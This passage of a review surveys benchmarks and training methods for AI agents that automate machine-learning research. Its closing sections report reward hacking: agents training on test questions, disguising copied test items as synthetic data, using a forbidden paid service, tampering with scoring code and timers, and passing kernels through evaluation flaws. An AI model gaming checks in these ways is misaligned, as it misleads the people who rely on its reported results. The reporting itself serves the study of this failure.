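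$$\phi = \frac{\sum_k \text{imp}_k}{\sum_k d_k/d_{\max}}$$

where both sums cover only the steps that beat the baseline. If two steps succeed, with improvements of 0.1 at half the maximum distance and 0.2 at the full distance, the density is 0.3/1.5 = 0.2. Zou and colleagues called the nine tasks with the highest density dense and the other nine sparse.

| Average improvement | Nine dense tasks | Nine sparse tasks |
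|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch (hill-climbing) | 0.349 | 0.035 |
| The AI Scientist, second version (tree search) | 0.318 | 0.067 |
| AdaptiveSearch | 0.345 | 0.071 |

Zou and colleagues built an agent called AdaptiveSearch to exploit the pattern. It hill-climbs until its best score has barely improved for 50 steps, then works on up to three separate branches. Each branch must start from a different kind of method, and changing only the hyperparameters doesn't count.

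The explanation is plausible, but $\phi$ is an imperfect measure of it. The explanation is about how often an edit helps, whereas $\phi$ ignores steps that failed to beat the baseline and so reflects the size of the gains more than their frequency. It also depends on how much room the baseline leaves for improvement. On a task about recognising unfamiliar images, the baseline scores 0.930 out of 1. Autoresearch improved it by 0.057, more than 80% of the distance left, yet the task counts as sparse. Zou and colleagues also sorted the tasks using the same runs they wanted to explain, and tried AdaptiveSearch on the same 18 tasks. Its success is encouraging, but it needs repeating on tasks that played no part in its design.

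### Why trying different things didn't help

To measure how many different ideas an agent tried, Zou and colleagues grouped each run's programs into families of similar code. The number of families per step had almost no relation to the final improvement (a rank correlation of 0.012, where 1 would be a perfect match). OpenEvolve, the evolutionary search, produced the most families, about eight per 100 valid steps compared with about three for Autoresearch. But its programs were small variations on the starting code and stayed closer to the baseline than any other agent's.

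Zou and colleagues conclude that an agent's distance from the baseline and whether it keeps to a few directions matter more. The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between distance and improvement is 0.115 overall, but it falls to 0.043 within the dense tasks and 0.026 within the sparse ones, neither of which is statistically significant. The correlation for keeping to a few directions also stops being significant within each group, so the overall correlations may come from differences between tasks. The finding that diversity didn't predict success is better supported, because the correlation is near zero in both groups.

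An earlier version of FML-bench, first released in October 2025, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Zou and colleagues compared three agents on eight tasks and reported that broad exploration worked best. The AI Scientist, which tests many ideas in parallel, had the best result on four tasks when it ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Greater diversity was associated with better performance on five of the eight tasks, although the statistical evidence for some of these was only suggestive.

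Several differences between the studies could explain the reversal. The earlier comparison didn't give all the agents the same model. Claude Code, the agent with the narrowest search, ran on Claude Opus 4.1 and completed only 7% of its assigned steps, often because the model ended the run early. AIDE completed 54% to 69% and could edit only one file at a time. The earlier scoring also favoured broad search, because an agent's result was the best test score of any program it had tried, so many scattered attempts gave it more chances of a lucky score. The newer version tests only the program with the best validation score. In the newer study, the earlier measure of diversity, which is the average spread of the programs around their centre, has a correlation of 0.094 with improvement, which is not significant.

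The newer study is a much better test, so broad exploration probably has no general advantage in a 100-step search. It may well have one in a longer search, because a hill-climber has more time to get stuck. Prime Intellect's agents, for example, did thousands of runs on a single problem.

Zou and colleagues also had a PhD student classify 1,620 sampled edits by hand. For every agent, the largest group of edits altered the learning recipe, such as the loss function, the optimiser, the training schedule or the way the program samples data. It's hard to say how much this differs from the hyperparameter tuning that Nathani and colleagues saw in MLGym. The edits sound more ambitious, but the category includes both a new kind of loss and a different learning-rate schedule, and the agents used stronger models.

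### Competition problems

Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues chose seven competitions for MLRC-Bench, aiming to leave out problems that an agent could solve by brute-force tuning. The tasks include merging several language models into one, predicting rainfall from satellite data and recovering the hidden triggers that make a sabotaged model misbehave. An agent can edit only the folder that holds its method. The program that scores best on development data is then evaluated on a hidden test.

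The benchmark measures how much of the distance between the baseline and the best human entry an agent covers:

$$s' = 100 \times \frac{s_{\text{agent}} - s_{\text{baseline}}}{s_{\text{human}} - s_{\text{baseline}}}$$

The best of the five models tested, an experimental version of Gemini, covered 9.3% on average, counting its best of eight attempts on each task. It covered 43.1% on rainfall prediction but averaged only 3.7% on the other six tasks. Zhang and colleagues think rainfall was easier because similar solutions, such as variants of U-Net, a well-known image network, are readily available online.

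More ambitious code didn't help much either. As the agents revised their programs, the code grew longer and slower without a proportionate gain in performance. Solutions that OpenAI's o1 rated as more innovative didn't perform better (the correlation was −0.06). These agents could therefore write solutions that looked new without getting any closer to the human winners. This doesn't prove that new methods fail, because a language model's novelty rating isn't the same as real novelty.

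The agents also did badly when someone else supplied the idea. GPT-4o averaged 5.4% on its own and 3.5% when given ideas from strong papers and competition entries. Human ideas did raise the chance that at least one of several attempts would succeed, but carrying out an idea was often harder than coming up with one.

All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their low scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared agents with the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks in 11 fields. The agents beat the published best on all 20, with an average relative improvement of 10.4% for Claude Opus.

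### Forcing a change of method

MLS-Bench restricts what agents can change in order to test whether they can invent something. In each of its 140 tasks, which cover 12 areas, the agent can edit only the component it is supposed to improve. Lyu and colleagues make the editable part just wide enough to hold every established strong method for the problem, and each of those methods, when rewritten inside it, must reproduce its published performance. If a method fails, they revise the task.

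The task rules also block the usual shortcuts. The number of passes through the data and the batch size have to stay within set ranges, and the agent can't improve its score by making the model larger. It can tune a hyperparameter freely only if that hyperparameter defines the method, as a learning-rate schedule does in a task about optimisers. Every solution runs in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes, and the task score is the geometric mean of the results.

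For a metric with a maximum, the score is

$$s = \left(\frac{x - x_{\text{worst}}}{x_{\max} - x_{\text{worst}}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

where $x_{\text{worst}}$ is the result of the worst human baseline, and $\gamma$ is set so that the best baseline scores 0.5. Suppose the baselines range from 70% to 80% accuracy. Then $\gamma$ is about 0.63, and a method with 85% accuracy scores 0.65, or 65 on the scale from 0 to 100 that the published results use. A score of 36 would correspond to about 76% accuracy.

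| | Average score after first test | Average score of final submission |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 |
| Best human method | – | 42.6 |

The human figure is below 50 because different baselines are best in different settings. The agents could read the full code of all the human baselines and could have scored fairly well by copying the strongest one. Even so, Claude Opus 4.6 beat the human average in only two of the 12 areas, robotics and optimisation. But Lyu and colleagues gave the agents only three tests per task and no web access, while the human methods had been selected through a much longer search. The result shows that agents can't reliably invent a better method in three tries, which is a fairly strict standard.

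When Lyu and colleagues let agents edit more of the code, the agents didn't do better. They often changed code unrelated to the task, introduced errors and scored worse. In another experiment, on five language-model training tasks, agents could split a computing budget between small trial models and larger ones, as a human researcher would. Of the five models tested as agents, only GPT-5.4 improved on its results under the fixed schedule, and the other four did worse.

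Experts who read the submissions found that agents mostly recombined parts of the baselines they had seen and presented the result as new. New components were rare, and the agents usually gave no reason why they should help. Under Hughes and colleagues' definition, these programs would not be very novel to someone who had read the baselines. The weaker models, DeepSeek and Qwen, tended to search over hyperparameters and describe this as discovering a method.

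### A raw model and ten hours

PostTrainBench, at the other extreme, gives agents a great deal of freedom in post-training, the stage that turns a language model trained to continue text into a useful assistant. The agent receives one of four small base models and one of seven benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science, programming, function calling (turning a request into a correctly formatted command), creative writing and health advice. It gets internet access but no starting code, data or suggested method.

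In one recorded run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Gemma 3 4B to write Python functions. It searched the web for a known dataset of programming exercises, wrote a filter to remove test questions, and started an ordinary fine-tuning run on 203,178 examples, which timed out after nearly six hours. Training on 20,000 examples instead raised Gemma's score from zero to 28.7%, and training on 30,000 raised it to 37.3%. The whole attempt cost $4.62 in model fees. The work was competent, but the agent was free to use any method, and it chose the standard one and spent most of its effort getting it to finish in time.

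Rank and colleagues combine the seven benchmarks in a weighted average, with more weight on those where official post-training brings a smaller gain. These are the main results from March 2026:

| | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| Official post-trained models | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, best agent | 23.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% |
| Base models shown a few examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
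| Base models with no examples | 7.5% |

Comparing the agents with the base model's 7.5% overstates their gains, because an untrained base model often fails by answering in the wrong format. On a multiple-choice science test it scores 8.5%, although random guessing would give 25%. Putting a few examples in the prompt fixes much of this without any training. Claude Opus 4.6 beats that simpler method by 5.1 points. Judging from the published scores and weights, function calling adds about 5.5 points to that lead, so on the other six benchmarks combined, ten hours of autonomous post-training did slightly worse than putting examples in the prompt.

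Agents beat professional developers at training models for function calling. One agent trained Gemma 3 4B to score 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Rank and colleagues point out that Google had to make its model good at many things, while the agent had to improve only one. Freedom over data and models made this result possible, but it also let some agents cheat, for example by training on test questions.

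The March results are no longer current, as *TrainExplorer* (2026) has since run newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, on the same 28 combinations of model and benchmark. According to *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), several recent systems improved performance by adding structure to the agent's work. AutoTrainess, for instance, gives the agent explicit procedures for planning, preparing data, training and evaluation. If agents do better when their approach to the task is restricted, then a lack of freedom was not what held them back.

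### If hill-climbing is enough

Doing well on a task that its designers call open-ended doesn't show that an agent is capable of open-ended research, because the agent may not need to use the freedom it has. The tasks do allow a huge range of solutions. An agent in PostTrainBench could in principle invent a new way of training language models. But in FML-bench, a program that remembers only its current best version did as well as an elaborate search.

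The obvious way to make tuning insufficient is to use a stronger baseline, but this may not work for long. The agents in Zhong and colleagues' study started from the best published models and still improved every one, almost entirely through engineering tricks and with hardly any scientific insight. This could support Anthropic's view that most progress consists of small measurable steps. It could also mean that many published records come from scientists who never had time to tune their models properly, leaving gains for the agents to find.

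If the agents are mainly collecting leftover gains, hill-climbing should slow down as agents keep reusing the same benchmarks, and strategies that use more of the available freedom should start to do better. FML-bench has a hint of this in its sparse tasks, where Autoresearch fell to sixth place out of seven. The leader there, AdaptiveSearch, improved on the baselines by only 0.071, so using more of the freedom helped only a little.

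## What happens when a model is trained on the score

The agents in MLGym, FML-bench and the other gyms compared so far used models with fixed weights, so whatever an agent learned on one task was lost before the next. Training on the score might do better, because the model could learn which kinds of experiment tend to work. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried this at Stanford in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. Chenglei Si had earlier led the study in which AI-generated ideas lost their early lead once people carried them out. In the new study, software carries out the ideas, and the team used the results first to guide an evolutionary search and then as the reward for reinforcement learning.

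### Turning an idea into a reward

The system separates having ideas from writing code. One language model, the ideator, describes an experiment in plain English. An automated executor then turns the description into a score, using three components:

1. The implementer asks a language model to write the code changes. It requests ten versions in parallel, and if a version doesn't fit the baseline program, it sends the error log back for up to two revisions. It keeps the first version that fits.
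2. The scheduler picks up the changed program, checks what hardware it needs and finds a free slot.
3. The worker, a cluster of GPUs, runs the experiment and uploads the results and logs.

The implementer checks that a change fits the program, but not that it does what the idea describes. The score therefore depends on the implementer as well as the idea. On one of the study's two tasks, 84% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas ran successfully when Sonnet implemented them, but only 42% did when GPT-5 implemented them.

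The pre-training task comes from the NanoGPT speedrun. The ideator proposes changes to a program that trains a language model with 124 million parameters for 25 minutes, and the reward is 1 divided by the final validation loss. The speedrun's usual metric is the time needed to reach a loss of 3.28, which Si and colleagues measured only for the best solution. They also froze the evaluation settings, because during development some programs had leaked future tokens to the model.

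In the post-training task, the ideator tries to improve the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. The reward is the highest validation accuracy the model reaches within a fixed training time. In both tasks, the ideator may propose anything from a new learning rate to a new architecture, and an idea that fails to run earns 0.

### What the search found

The search starts with a batch of new ideas, 50 for post-training or 80 for pre-training. In the next round, half the ideas are variants of earlier ones that beat the baseline. The other half come from prompting the ideator with a random sample of past ideas and asking for something different. The share of variants grows from round to round.

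| | Baseline | Best of the search | Best human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training, accuracy | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Pre-training, minutes to the target loss | 35.9 | 19.7 | 2.1 |

The human post-training result comes from a graduate course at Stanford, where an assignment gave students the same problem and time limit. The search beat the best student by only 0.6 points, and its result is the highest of 500 ideas, so the lead may be partly luck. In pre-training, the search cut the baseline's time by 45%, but the speedrun record of December 2025 was still about nine times faster.

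Feedback from earlier rounds helped GPT-5 on the pre-training task, where the search did significantly better than sampling the same number of independent ideas. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving early, and only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better solutions as the search went on.

Si and colleagues also had a language model sort the ideas. An idea counts as hyperparameter tuning if it can be carried out by changing the program's existing settings, and as algorithmic if it needs new code.

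| Task and model | Hyperparameter ideas, share | Hyperparameter, average | Hyperparameter, best | Algorithmic, average | Algorithmic, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training (accuracy), GPT-5 | 5.0% | 45.0% | 50.2% | 44.5% | 60.0% |
| Post-training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.1% | 48.4% | 69.4% | 45.0% | 67.4% |
| Post-training, Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7% | 44.4% | 50.4% | 46.5% | 61.6% |
| Pre-training (loss, lower is better), GPT-5 | 15.4% | 3.254 | 3.195 | 3.894 | 3.170 |
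| Pre-training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.3% | 3.251 | 3.208 | 3.679 | 3.208 |
| Pre-training, Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.7% | 3.329 | 3.147 | 3.419 | 3.141 |

These agents did far more than tune hyperparameters, which was mostly what Nathani and colleagues saw agents do in MLGym a year earlier. However, the algorithmic category includes any change that needs new code, even a familiar one. The best post-training recipe counts as hyperparameter tuning. Sonnet found that a simpler, older training rule worked better than the baseline's in this set-up, then tuned the settings around it.

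In five of the six rows, the algorithmic ideas did worse on average than the hyperparameter ideas, but the best idea was algorithmic in four rows and tied in a fifth. This is partly because the models proposed more algorithmic ideas, so there were more chances for one to score high. But writing new code is also riskier, and a method that rewards the average score will tend to discourage it.

Some of the ideas resembled papers from the previous three months. Sonnet, for example, proposed rewarding a model for giving varied answers to the same question. When the executor tried this idea, accuracy fell to 19.2%, far below the baseline. Training on that score would have steered the model strongly away from the idea, even though the fault may have been in the code or the settings.

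### How GRPO uses a score

For the reinforcement-learning experiment, Si and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, an open model weaker than the ones they had used for the search. They used GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, a common way to train language models on problems that a program can check. (The baseline program in the post-training task also uses GRPO, to train its small mathematics model.) It works like this:

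1. Give the model a prompt and sample a group of answers. Here the prompt contains the baseline code and asks for an idea to improve it.
2. Score every answer. Here the executor runs every idea.
3. Compare each score $r_i$ with the rest of its group. If the group's scores have mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the answer's advantage is
$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$
4. Adjust the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one become less likely. A limit on each update keeps the model from changing too abruptly.
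5. Sample a new group from the updated model and repeat.

A group contained 256 ideas on the post-training task and 128 on the pre-training task. Each pre-training experiment needs eight GPUs, so one round could use 1,024 GPUs for 25 minutes, or about 427 GPU-hours.

### A better average and no better best

| | Average reward at the start | Average reward at the end | Baseline program's reward | Best reward per round |
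|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training, 40 rounds | 0.253 | 0.343 | 0.480 | no clear rise |
| Pre-training, 68 rounds | 0.194 | 0.246 | 0.307 | no clear rise |

The average reward rose substantially on both tasks during this training, which is the usual standard for success. But even at the end, the average proposal earned less reward than the unmodified baseline program would have.

The averages include a zero for every idea that failed to run. If every idea that ran had exactly matched the baseline, the rise on the post-training task would mean that the share of working ideas grew from 53% to 71%, and the rise on the pre-training task would mean that it grew from 63% to 80%. The model could therefore have produced the whole improvement by proposing ideas that were easier to implement.

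As further evidence, the chain of reasoning that the model writes before stating an idea became much shorter in both experiments, while the ideas themselves stayed about as long. In other work, such as DeepSeek-R1, training on checkable problems made the reasoning longer. Si and colleagues found that, in the first 20 rounds, the ideas with the longest reasoning ran successfully less often than those with the shortest. They suspect that longer reasoning led to more complicated ideas, which were more likely to fail and receive no reward.

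The proposals also became much less varied, an effect known as diversity collapse. On the pre-training task, two ideas made up 51 of the 128 proposals at the start and 119 of 128 by the end. One idea replaces RMSNorm with LayerNorm, a similar way of rescaling the signals inside a network. The other averages the network's weights from several points in its training.

Neither idea is bad. Opus's best solution in the search also used weight averaging, along with several other changes. But proposals about anything else fell from 77 per round to 9, so the model spent nearly all its computing time on experiments whose results it had already seen.

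### Why the average misleads

Suppose a safe idea always scores 50, while a risky one scores 70 one time in five and otherwise 0. The safe idea averages 50 and the risky one $0.2 \times 70 = 14$. If the model tries each idea 50 times and keeps the best result, the safe idea still gives 50, but the risky one gives 70 unless all 50 tries fail, which has a probability of $0.8^{50}$, or about 1 in 70,000.

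GRPO would favour the safe idea anyway. In a typical group of five safe and five risky proposals, each safe proposal scores 50, one risky proposal scores 70 and the other four score 0, so the mean is 32. Each safe proposal is 18 points above the mean. The successful risky proposal is 38 above and gets the largest boost, but the four failures are each 32 below, so the risky proposals average 18 below the mean.

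The risky idea has to succeed more than 71% of the time to have a better average result than the safer one, but only about 2.5% of the time to have a better expected best result over 50 tries. If its success rate is between these two figures, training on the average favors the safer idea even though the risky one is better over 50 tries.

The actual pre-training reward penalized risky ideas even more. The baseline's loss of 3.255 earns a reward of 0.307, and the best solution Opus found in the entire search, with a loss of 3.141, earns 0.318. Finding that solution would raise the model's reward by 0.011, while a crash would lower it by 0.307. An idea that good would have to run successfully more than 96% of the time to earn more on average than an edit that changes nothing. The choice of reward may therefore have contributed a good deal to the collapse on this task, along with GRPO.

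Si and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They added a sample of the previous round's ideas and results to the prompt. This brought no significant improvement.
- They added a reward for longer output, capped at 0.3. The reasoning stopped shrinking, but the total reward stopped rising.
- They subtracted a penalty for sharing words with the previous round's ideas. The ideas stayed about as varied as before and the reward rose, but not markedly faster than in the main experiment.

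They stopped all three early, so these are weak tests. The reported results also come from the post-training task, but the count of 119 out of 128 comes from the pre-training task, where a penalty for repetition might have made more difference. Co-author Zitong Yang later included the project in his dissertation, *Continually self-improving AI* (Yang, 2026). In the abstract, he emphasises what AI can find by searching over training algorithms and doesn't mention reinforcement learning.

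### Rewarding the best result

If the average is the wrong target, one can train on something closer to the maximum. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, do this with a method called TTT-Discover. They point out that a model can have a very low average reward and still succeed, as long as it beats the best known solution once. Their objective is

$$J_\beta = \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

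where $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ controls how strongly high rewards count. Dividing $J_\beta$ by $\beta$ puts it back on the scale of the scores. In the example above, the safe idea is then worth 50 whatever $\beta$ is. The risky idea is worth close to its average of 14 when $\beta$ is tiny, 40 when $\beta$ is 0.05, 54 when it is 0.1 and 67 when it is 0.5. As $\beta$ grows further, its value approaches the maximum of 70.

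In training, each solution gets a weight of $e^{\beta R}$ divided by the average of that quantity, and the model moves towards solutions whose weight is above 1. The same ten proposals show how this changes the outcome:

| Proposals in the group | Score | Score minus the mean | Weight minus 1, with $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five safe ideas | 50 | +18 | −0.19 |
| One risky idea that works | 70 | +38 | +4.95 |
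| Four risky ideas that fail | 0 | −32 | −0.99 |
| Average of the five risky ideas | 14 | −18 | +0.19 |

The model now moves towards the risky idea. TTT-Discover keeps adjusting $\beta$ during training, because a large value makes early training unstable and a small one has almost no effect later, when the improvements are tiny.

The method also stores earlier solutions and builds on them. It chooses which to start from based on the best result each has led to, with a bonus for solutions it has rarely tried. A full run produces 25,600 solutions to one problem and costs about $500.

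Yuksekgonul and colleagues applied the method to mathematics, programming contests, biology and GPU kernels, which are the small programs that do a model's arithmetic on a GPU. It beat the best known results on most of the problems. On one kernel problem, they removed parts of the method to see how much each contributed. The best human-written kernel takes 1,371 microseconds on the GPU used for the comparison.

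| Training | Starting point | Best runtime, microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the best, $\beta$ adjusted | earlier solutions | 1,203 |
| Favours the best, $\beta$ fixed | earlier solutions | 1,484 |
| Average reward | earlier solutions | 1,986 |
| None | earlier solutions | 2,061 |
| Favours the best, $\beta$ adjusted | from scratch | 5,274 |
| Average reward | from scratch | 5,329 |
| None | from scratch | 5,352 |

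Training on the average reward barely improved the best result, whether or not the model could build on earlier solutions. This agrees with what Si and colleagues found on quite different problems. Favouring the best results during training made a large difference when the model could build on earlier solutions, but helped little when it had to start from scratch each time.

The Stanford experiment had neither feature, since every proposal changed the same baseline program and GRPO rewarded average performance. Adding past results to the prompt came somewhat closer to reuse but left the reward unchanged. The kernel table suggests that changing only one of them may not be enough. But the table covers only one problem, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that further tuning might have improved the weaker versions. They did not test TTT-Discover on the Stanford tasks.

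### Whether the collapse goes away

An objective that favours the best result can still cause a collapse. Once one kind of solution is in the lead, the largest weights go to more solutions of that kind. Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, looked for this in TTT-Discover on four mathematics problems. They sorted the working programs into families by the kind of algorithm used and measured variety by entropy:

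$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of programs in family $k$. Two equally common families give 1 bit, and a split of 90% to 10% gives 0.47. After six rounds of ordinary TTT-Discover, a single family made up 82% to 93% of the programs on every problem.

The remedy is to train five small sets of additional weights on top of the same model, with a term in the training objective that keeps the five from becoming alike. When the five versions predict different continuations of a program, the model has probably not learned much about that kind of program yet, so it receives a bonus for exploring it.

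| Problem (higher is better) | Best score, TTT-Discover | Best score, with the bonus | Variety, TTT-Discover | Variety, with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | 0.6381 | 0.6406 | 0.70 bits | 1.71 bits |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.8532 | 0.8563 | 0.50 bits | 1.12 bits |
| Circle packing | 2.6302 | 2.6359 | 0.70 bits | 1.23 bits |
| Erdős' minimum overlap | 2.6174 | 2.6167 | 0.67 bits | 1.62 bits |

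The bonus preserved much more variety, and the best score rose slightly on three problems. On the Erdős problem, variety more than doubled but the best score fell slightly. Riaz and colleagues conclude that preserving variety is a precondition for discovery, but these results don't support a claim that strong. They ran each comparison once, with an 8-billion-parameter model and only 384 solutions per problem.

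In a larger study, *CURIO*, Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026) add a curiosity bonus to TTT-Discover. A small network learns to predict how the model's internal state will change from one token to the next. When the model picks a token other than its most likely choices, it gets a larger reward if the network's prediction was badly wrong and a smaller one if it was nearly right. The weight of the bonus shrinks during training.

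Feng and colleagues tested a curiosity bonus on models with 8 to 235 billion parameters. The bonus improved the results on five of six mathematics problems and matched the best known result on the sixth. It also improved results on a biology task at every model size. The largest gain was 18.3%. They averaged three runs of each comparison, so the case for an exploration bonus no longer depends on single runs.

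Feng and colleagues also measured how much the programs differed from one another. With ordinary TTT-Discover, this diversity did not collapse steadily. On the Erdős problem, the diversity score was 290 in the first stage of training, 206 in the third and 331 in the last. With the curiosity bonus, the scores were 329, 285 and 411. This doesn't necessarily contradict Riaz and colleagues, since a model can write many different programs in one family. Feng and colleagues caution that differences in code don't prove that the ideas differ.

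So an exploration bonus can reduce the collapse, at least on problems where checking a solution takes little compute. Machine-learning experiments take more. TTT-Discover tries 512 solutions in each of its 50 rounds, and the same number of full-length pre-training experiments would take about 85,000 GPU-hours.

### Imitating good runs

TTT-Discover trains a model on one problem to find a good solution, not to make the model a better researcher. It keeps the best solution and doesn't use the trained model again. Si and colleagues also trained on one problem at a time, and they report no test of the trained ideator on any other problem. Neither study can therefore show whether a model learns something about research in general.

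*ML-AutoResearch* provides better evidence on this, although it uses imitation learning instead of reinforcement learning. A stronger teacher model attempts many tasks, and a smaller student model learns to reproduce the teacher's successful runs, which are selected by score.

It would be hard to write enough tasks by hand, so GPT-5 generated them. It proposed 1,000 research topics, and a search of Hugging Face datasets found suitable data for most of those that needed it. For the 914 topics that passed this stage, GPT-5 wrote the starting code and the evaluation script, then attempted the task to check that everything ran. If something broke, it repaired the code or started again. This produced 555 working tasks.

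GPT-5 then attempted each task up to 256 times, producing about 34,000 recorded runs. Filtering cut these to 17,000. The most effective filter kept only runs that beat the baseline. Another removed runs longer than 32,768 tokens, about 35% of the total. The remaining runs became training data for three sizes of Qwen3. The paper tests the trained models on MLGym and on MLAgentBench, whose code and evaluators differ from those of the training tasks.

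| Student | MLGym AUP, before | MLGym AUP, after | Gain | MLAgentBench, before | MLAgentBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.911 | 0.963 | 5.7% | 0.000 | 0.101 |
| 8 billion | 0.892 | 0.973 | 9.1% | 0.044 | 0.215 |
| 14 billion | 0.929 | 0.984 | 5.9% | 0.126 | 0.420 |

These figures are all averages over three evaluation runs. If the paper scored the models before and after training in the same comparison, the differences in AUP correspond to task scores about 13%, 21% and 14% better on a geometric average. The MLAgentBench results vary a lot between runs. For the two smaller students, the standard deviation after training is about as large as the average.

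Still, the gains appear at every size and on both benchmarks, and the students have probably not just memorised the answers. No sequence of eight words appears in both the training tasks and the benchmark tasks, and only 6 of the 555 training tasks scored as fairly similar in meaning to any MLGym task. On a version of Karpathy's Autoresearch task, the trained models also proposed better hyperparameters at the first attempt, improving the result by 5%. The training tasks use MLGym's format, so part of the gain on MLGym may come from familiarity with the commands.

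The skills that carry over seem to be mostly those of running experiments. Before training, the students often repeated the same kind of ineffective edit until they ran out of steps. Afterwards they usually escaped such loops, and their most common failure was submitting results in the wrong format. This is a useful improvement for a small model, but it doesn't require better ideas. *ML-AutoResearch* acknowledges that its training teaches agents to act on feedback and refine their work, but does not directly reward exploration or novelty.

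The filters probably limit what the students can learn, too. GPT-5 never beat the baseline on 195 of the 555 tasks, so a filter for success leaves the students no examples from those tasks. The length limit removes the longest runs, which may include some more ambitious ones. The paper doesn't measure whether the students' ideas become less varied.

The obvious next step, which the paper also proposes, is to train a model on the generated tasks with reinforcement learning. With hundreds of different problems, the model could not get much reward by suggesting LayerNorm every time. It might still learn to make a safe edit on every task if the reward is an average and a crashed run gets zero. How much this matters depends on the model's job. A higher average is useful for an agent that runs other people's experiments, because it should be reliable, but a model used to generate new ideas can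 fail often and still be useful.

Other groups have trained research agents this way. According to *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026), reinforcement learning improves such agents more than prompting does, but the need to run every solution limits the training. The paper therefore uses world models, which learn to predict the result of an action so that the agent doesn't always have to carry it out. This could allow far more attempts. But a model that has learned from past experiments will probably predict familiar ideas best, so its errors could add to the pressure towards safe proposals.

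## Whether the measured gains are real and hold elsewhere

An agent can raise its score by cheating or by luck, and search and training both count the higher score as progress. A real gain means little if the baseline is weak, and even an improvement over a strong baseline may disappear on a larger model or a different task.

### Cheating in PostTrainBench

Reward hacking means raising a score without serving the purpose the score stands for. PostTrainBench gave agents many opportunities to do this, because they had internet access, chose their own training data and targeted public benchmarks. The rules forbade them to train on test questions, change the evaluation code or submit a different model. Rank and colleagues had a language model audit the code and data of each run. In an extended round of testing, the auditing model flagged contamination (test material in the training data) 23 times,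 across five agents.

The contamination took several forms:

- Some agents simply trained on the test. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science benchmark and repeated them ten times so that the model would memorise them.
- Others copied test questions into their own scripts and labelled them synthetic examples. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 renamed the functions in the copied problems but left the logic and the test cases unchanged.
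- Some studied which test items the model got wrong, or how the grader awarded points, and wrote training data to match.
- Claude Opus 4.6 also used a public dataset that contains problems derived from the test. This is harder to detect, and an agent could do it by accident.

Two agents broke other rules after struggling for a long time. Kimi K2.5 gave up on training and submitted the official version of the model, which it disclosed in its script. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted after two and a half hours that it must not use OpenAI's paid service to generate training data, but did so around hour seven. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text the agent could see.

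Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding exploits, because Claude Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags (12 in 84 runs). The pattern is weak, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags.

Any run the auditor flags gets the untrained model's score. This protects the leaderboard only as far as the auditor is right, and the paper acknowledges that it can miss cases. GPT-5.1 Codex Max produced the 89% function-calling result that beat Google's own model. On that benchmark, the same agent trained three of the four base models on test data, apparently because the data sits in a folder labelled "train". The auditor presumably cleared the 89% run, but I would want someone to check it by hand.

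### Fake speed-ups and leaked answers

Tasks that measure running time have an equally poor record. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes OpenAI's o3 taking answers that the scoring code had already computed, tampering with the comparison that checks an answer, and interfering with the timer. o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, METR's broad set of software tasks, but in roughly 30% of runs on the research tasks of RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually cheated in every run.

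METR suggests this is partly because the model could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. Harder tasks and a different scaffold may also have contributed. MLGym also lets agents read the evaluation script, but not change it.

The model understood the task. When METR asked o3 whether one of its cheating plans matched the user's intention, it answered "no" all ten times. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference. It still cheated in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists, with real consequences. METR knows of only one comparable case of cheating among its human participants, who earned money for high scores.

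In February 2025, Sakana AI reported that its AI CUDA Engineer had sped up 186 of 250 GPU kernels, by a median factor of 1.52 and in some cases by 50 or more. Outsiders could not reproduce the claims. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company then admitted that its system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

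Sakana's follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), gives examples of kernels that pass the checks of KernelBench, a widely used benchmark from Stanford, with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. The paper's replacement benchmark tests kernels under more varied conditions and also tests the backward pass, the part of the calculation needed to train a model. KernelBench's developers have tightened their tests as well. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists kernels that hand the work to an existing library, kernels that the program never calls, and kernels that compute nothing but pass because of how the test reuses memory. It also offers a guideline for checking whether a claimed speed is plausible.

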